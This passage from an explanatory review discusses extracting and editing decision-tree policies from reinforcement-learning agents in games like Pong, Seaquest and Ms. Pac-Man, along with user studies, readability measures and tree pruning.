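Delfosse and colleagues fixed the fault by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training a new agent, rather than by repairing the original networks. The new agent scored 17.5 on ordinary Pong, about the same as the agent that could see the opponent (17.2), and it could also play when the opponent was invisible.

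### Correcting a tree by hand

INTERPRETER makes a smaller correction possible, because its output is a short program that a person can edit. Its trees can test the difference between two features as well as single features, and it merges branches that lead to the same action. Here is its program for Pong, with plainer names. The positions are rescaled, and a larger y means lower on the screen:

```
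if paddle_y - ball_y <= -0.59:
    if ball_x <= -0.61: up
    else: if paddle_y - ball_y <= -0.81: down, else stay
else if ball_x <= 0.05:
    if opponent_y <= 0.25: down, else up
else:
    if ball_x - ball_y > -0.20
       and paddle_y - ball_y > -0.43: up, else stay
```

One of the six conditions uses the opponent's vertical position, and it applies only when the ball is toward the opponent's side. If the opponent stops moving after its return, this condition has the same result wherever the ball goes. The researchers replaced the opponent's vertical position with the ball's. Without retraining, the edited program did equally well in ordinary Pong and no longer lost points when the opponent stopped.

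Researchers also edited a program copied from a neural network that plays Seaquest, a game in which a submarine is meant to rescue divers. The game gives points for shooting enemies but none for picking up divers, so both the network and the program rarely brought divers to the surface. Adding one line at the top of the program, which sends the submarine up when a diver's position is above zero, raised the share of games with at least one rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%.

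The tree was less essential to this discovery than in Pong. The most important features in the Seaquest program had nothing to do with the divers, which was a clue, but anyone watching the game could see that the submarine was fighting sharks instead of rescuing divers. The problem was also visible in Kangaroo, where Delfosse and colleagues' agent stayed at the bottom punching monkeys instead of climbing to rescue its young. After they changed the reward and retrained the agent, it completed the level.

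The edits to the Pong and Seaquest programs did not change the networks they were extracted from, so a network that still controls the game would keep the fault.

### What user studies have tested

An extracted tree is useful only to readers who can follow it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* includes a survey of 19 machine-learning practitioners, who compared four kinds of policy for Pong. They rated each from 0 to 10 on how well they could see which features mattered, follow the choice of action, check the reasons for it and correct mistakes. INTERPRETER's program got the highest ratings for the first three and was rated the easiest to adjust.

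The survey measured impressions more than understanding. Participants were told they did not have to read the policies carefully, and they were not asked to work out what action a policy would take. One of the competing policies was a set of long polynomial equations, so a short program was likely to look easier by comparison.

Qian and colleagues showed 50 participants a tree for Ms. Pac-Man and asked which action it would choose in each of four states. They recorded the answers and the time taken, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The results appear only as charts, and the text gives no overall figure for accuracy, time or trust.

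The task also had little to do with the game. A neural network had compressed the screen into 16 unnamed numbers, which were the tree's features. In the second question, feature 12 was about 6,893 (the 2025 tree's threshold is 14,173), feature 4 was about 765 (threshold 2,305) and feature 2 was about 6,188 (threshold 6,695). All three values are below their thresholds, so the answer is action 7. A participant could get this right by comparing three pairs of numbers, without learning anything about ghosts or pellets.

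Another problem is that the 2026 version presents the four questions as based on its new tree, but that tree starts by testing feature 13, and the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12. The participants seem to have used the 2025 tree, so their answers are not evidence about the 2026 tree.

Qian and colleagues also had a language model explain the tree in words. For one state, the explanation was essentially that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. When the features have no meaning, readers learn no more from such an explanation than from the path through the tree.

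Their tree for landing a spacecraft is easier to read. The path for one state also has three tests: whether the vertical speed is below −0.05, whether the craft is rotating at less than 0.02, and whether the vertical speed is below −0.1. The action is to fire the main engine, which makes sense because the craft is falling and the engine slows it down. Both paths have the same number of tests, so the difference in readability comes from the features they test.

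Older experiments give better evidence about how the format of the rules affects people's ability to use them. In their *Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues had people solve problems using decision tables, trees, ordinary if-then rules and rules with weighted sums. People were most accurate, fastest and most confident with the tables, which set out the combinations of conditions in a grid. Trees may therefore not be the best format even for small models, although a grid soon becomes unwieldy as conditions are added.

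Silva and colleagues asked people to work out what policies for cart-pole would do. Participants found a tree and a rule list easier to interpret than a neural network. Cart-pole has only four inputs, all with clear meanings, so this was a favourable case for trees.

These experiments measure whether people can apply a model in front of them, but not whether they come away with a correct idea of the network behind it. Testing that would require participants to study the tree and then predict the network's actions, including in states where the tree gives a different action.

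### Measures that replace readers

User studies are expensive, so most papers count nodes or leaves instead. Kohler and colleagues tried to improve on this for their 40,000 small policies, using the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's distinction between working out one action and reading the whole policy. They measured how long a computer takes to choose an action for the first, and the size of the policy in bytes for the second.

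Measuring size and measuring time per action can give opposite results. A balanced tree with 127 tests has 127 thresholds to read, but each decision uses only seven of them. A network with four inputs, two layers of four units and two outputs has only 50 weights and biases, but a person working out one action would have to use all 50. Kohler and colleagues found that trees were better than networks on time per action, but some networks were better than trees on size.

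They first had to rewrite every policy as a plain list of steps in the programming language Python. Without this, policies of the same type took about the same time whatever their size. In INTERPRETER's results, a tree took an average of 236 microseconds per action in a standard software library and about 8 as an equivalent Python program. (The text gives 79 microseconds for the Python version, but the detailed results average 7.9.) Both versions use the same logic, so the thirtyfold difference comes from the software and has nothing to do with readability.

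Even with a common format, computer time is a rough substitute for human effort. A computer multiplies two decimals about as easily as it compares them, but most people find multiplying harder. Size in bytes is also flawed, because replacing "x7" with "opponent_y" makes a program larger but easier to read. Kohler and colleagues support their measures by showing that they agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier than equations, but they did not test the measures on new participants.

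Their measures suggest that the number of inputs helps predict how hard a task will be to explain. When they used features of each task to predict how long its policies would take per action, the number of inputs accounted for 81% of the predictive importance. When they predicted policy size, it accounted for 36%, still more than any other feature.

### Pruning for readability

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* starts with large trees copied from the network and prunes them while checking the score. Like Trepan, it merges leaves that give the same action. Two of its pruning methods go further by limiting the tree's depth or removing tests where nearly all cases already have the same action.

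The most successful method on most tasks counts how often the running policy visits each node. It removes a batch of the least visited nodes and measures the score again. If the score falls too far, it restores the nodes, splits the batch in half and tries each half separately. This check is needed because a rarely visited node may handle a critical state, such as the moment before the lander touches the ground.

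The program limits both the loss at each step and the total loss. Suppose the original tree scores 200, and the user allows a loss of 10 points per step and 40 overall. The first pruned tree must score at least 190. If it scores 191, the next must score at least 181, and no tree may score below 160. If a pruned tree happens to score above 200, the next one still needs only 190.

On cart-pole, one pruning step reduced a tree from eight leaves to six without lowering its score. The results for a lander with continuous controls were less regular. The original lander network scored 262, where 200 counts as solving the task.

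| Leaves | Average score | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | ± 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | ± 125.5 |
| 116 | 137.9 | ± 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | ± 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | ± 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves scored higher than the one with 116. The researchers suggest that pruning sometimes improves a tree by removing overfitted branches, but the spreads are so large that some of the variation may be chance. On most tasks, the score declined gradually, then fell sharply once the tree became too small.

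The study has no human participants and measures readability by the number of leaves. The researchers acknowledge that a larger tree with clear features may be easier to read than a smaller one without them. Pruning also makes the tree a worse explanation in one respect, because the program keeps any cut that maintains the score, even if the tree no longer agrees with the network. If a branch records odd behavior in the network and can be cut without lowering the score, the program removes it, although a person studying the network might have wanted to know about that behavior.

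### How large a tree people can read

None of these studies gives a size at which people stop understanding a tree. That size also depends on whether they want to check one decision or understand the whole policy. VIPER's tree for Atari Pong has 384 tests. If it were perfectly balanced, each decision would take at most nine tests. At five seconds per test, checking one decision would take up to 45 seconds, and reading the whole tree would take 32 minutes. The half-cheetah tree has 4,878 tests. If it were also balanced, a decision would take up to 13 tests, or just over a minute, but reading the whole tree would take nearly seven hours. Real trees are less balanced, so some paths are longer.

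A person can read every test in a tree and still not understand how the tests work together. INTERPRETER's Pong program has only six conditions, so the researchers could study it as a whole and see at once where it used the opponent's position. In a tree with 384 tests, they would probably have needed a program to find this.

Programs limited to 64 nodes matched or beat their networks on six of eight Atari games, so small trees can work beyond toy problems. But the same limit was too low for two simulated walking robots. The short programs also depend on tests that combine two features, which Deproost and colleagues consider harder to read than tests of one feature. That depends on the features, since the ball's height minus the paddle's height is a distance, whereas nitrogen minus biomass has no obvious meaning.

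A paper may show a smaller tree than the one it reports scores for. Qian and colleagues show their trees cut to three levels so that readers can follow them, but they report fidelity and game scores for the full trees. For Ms. Pac-Man, the full tree nearly matched the network's score, but they do not report how well the three-level tree plays.
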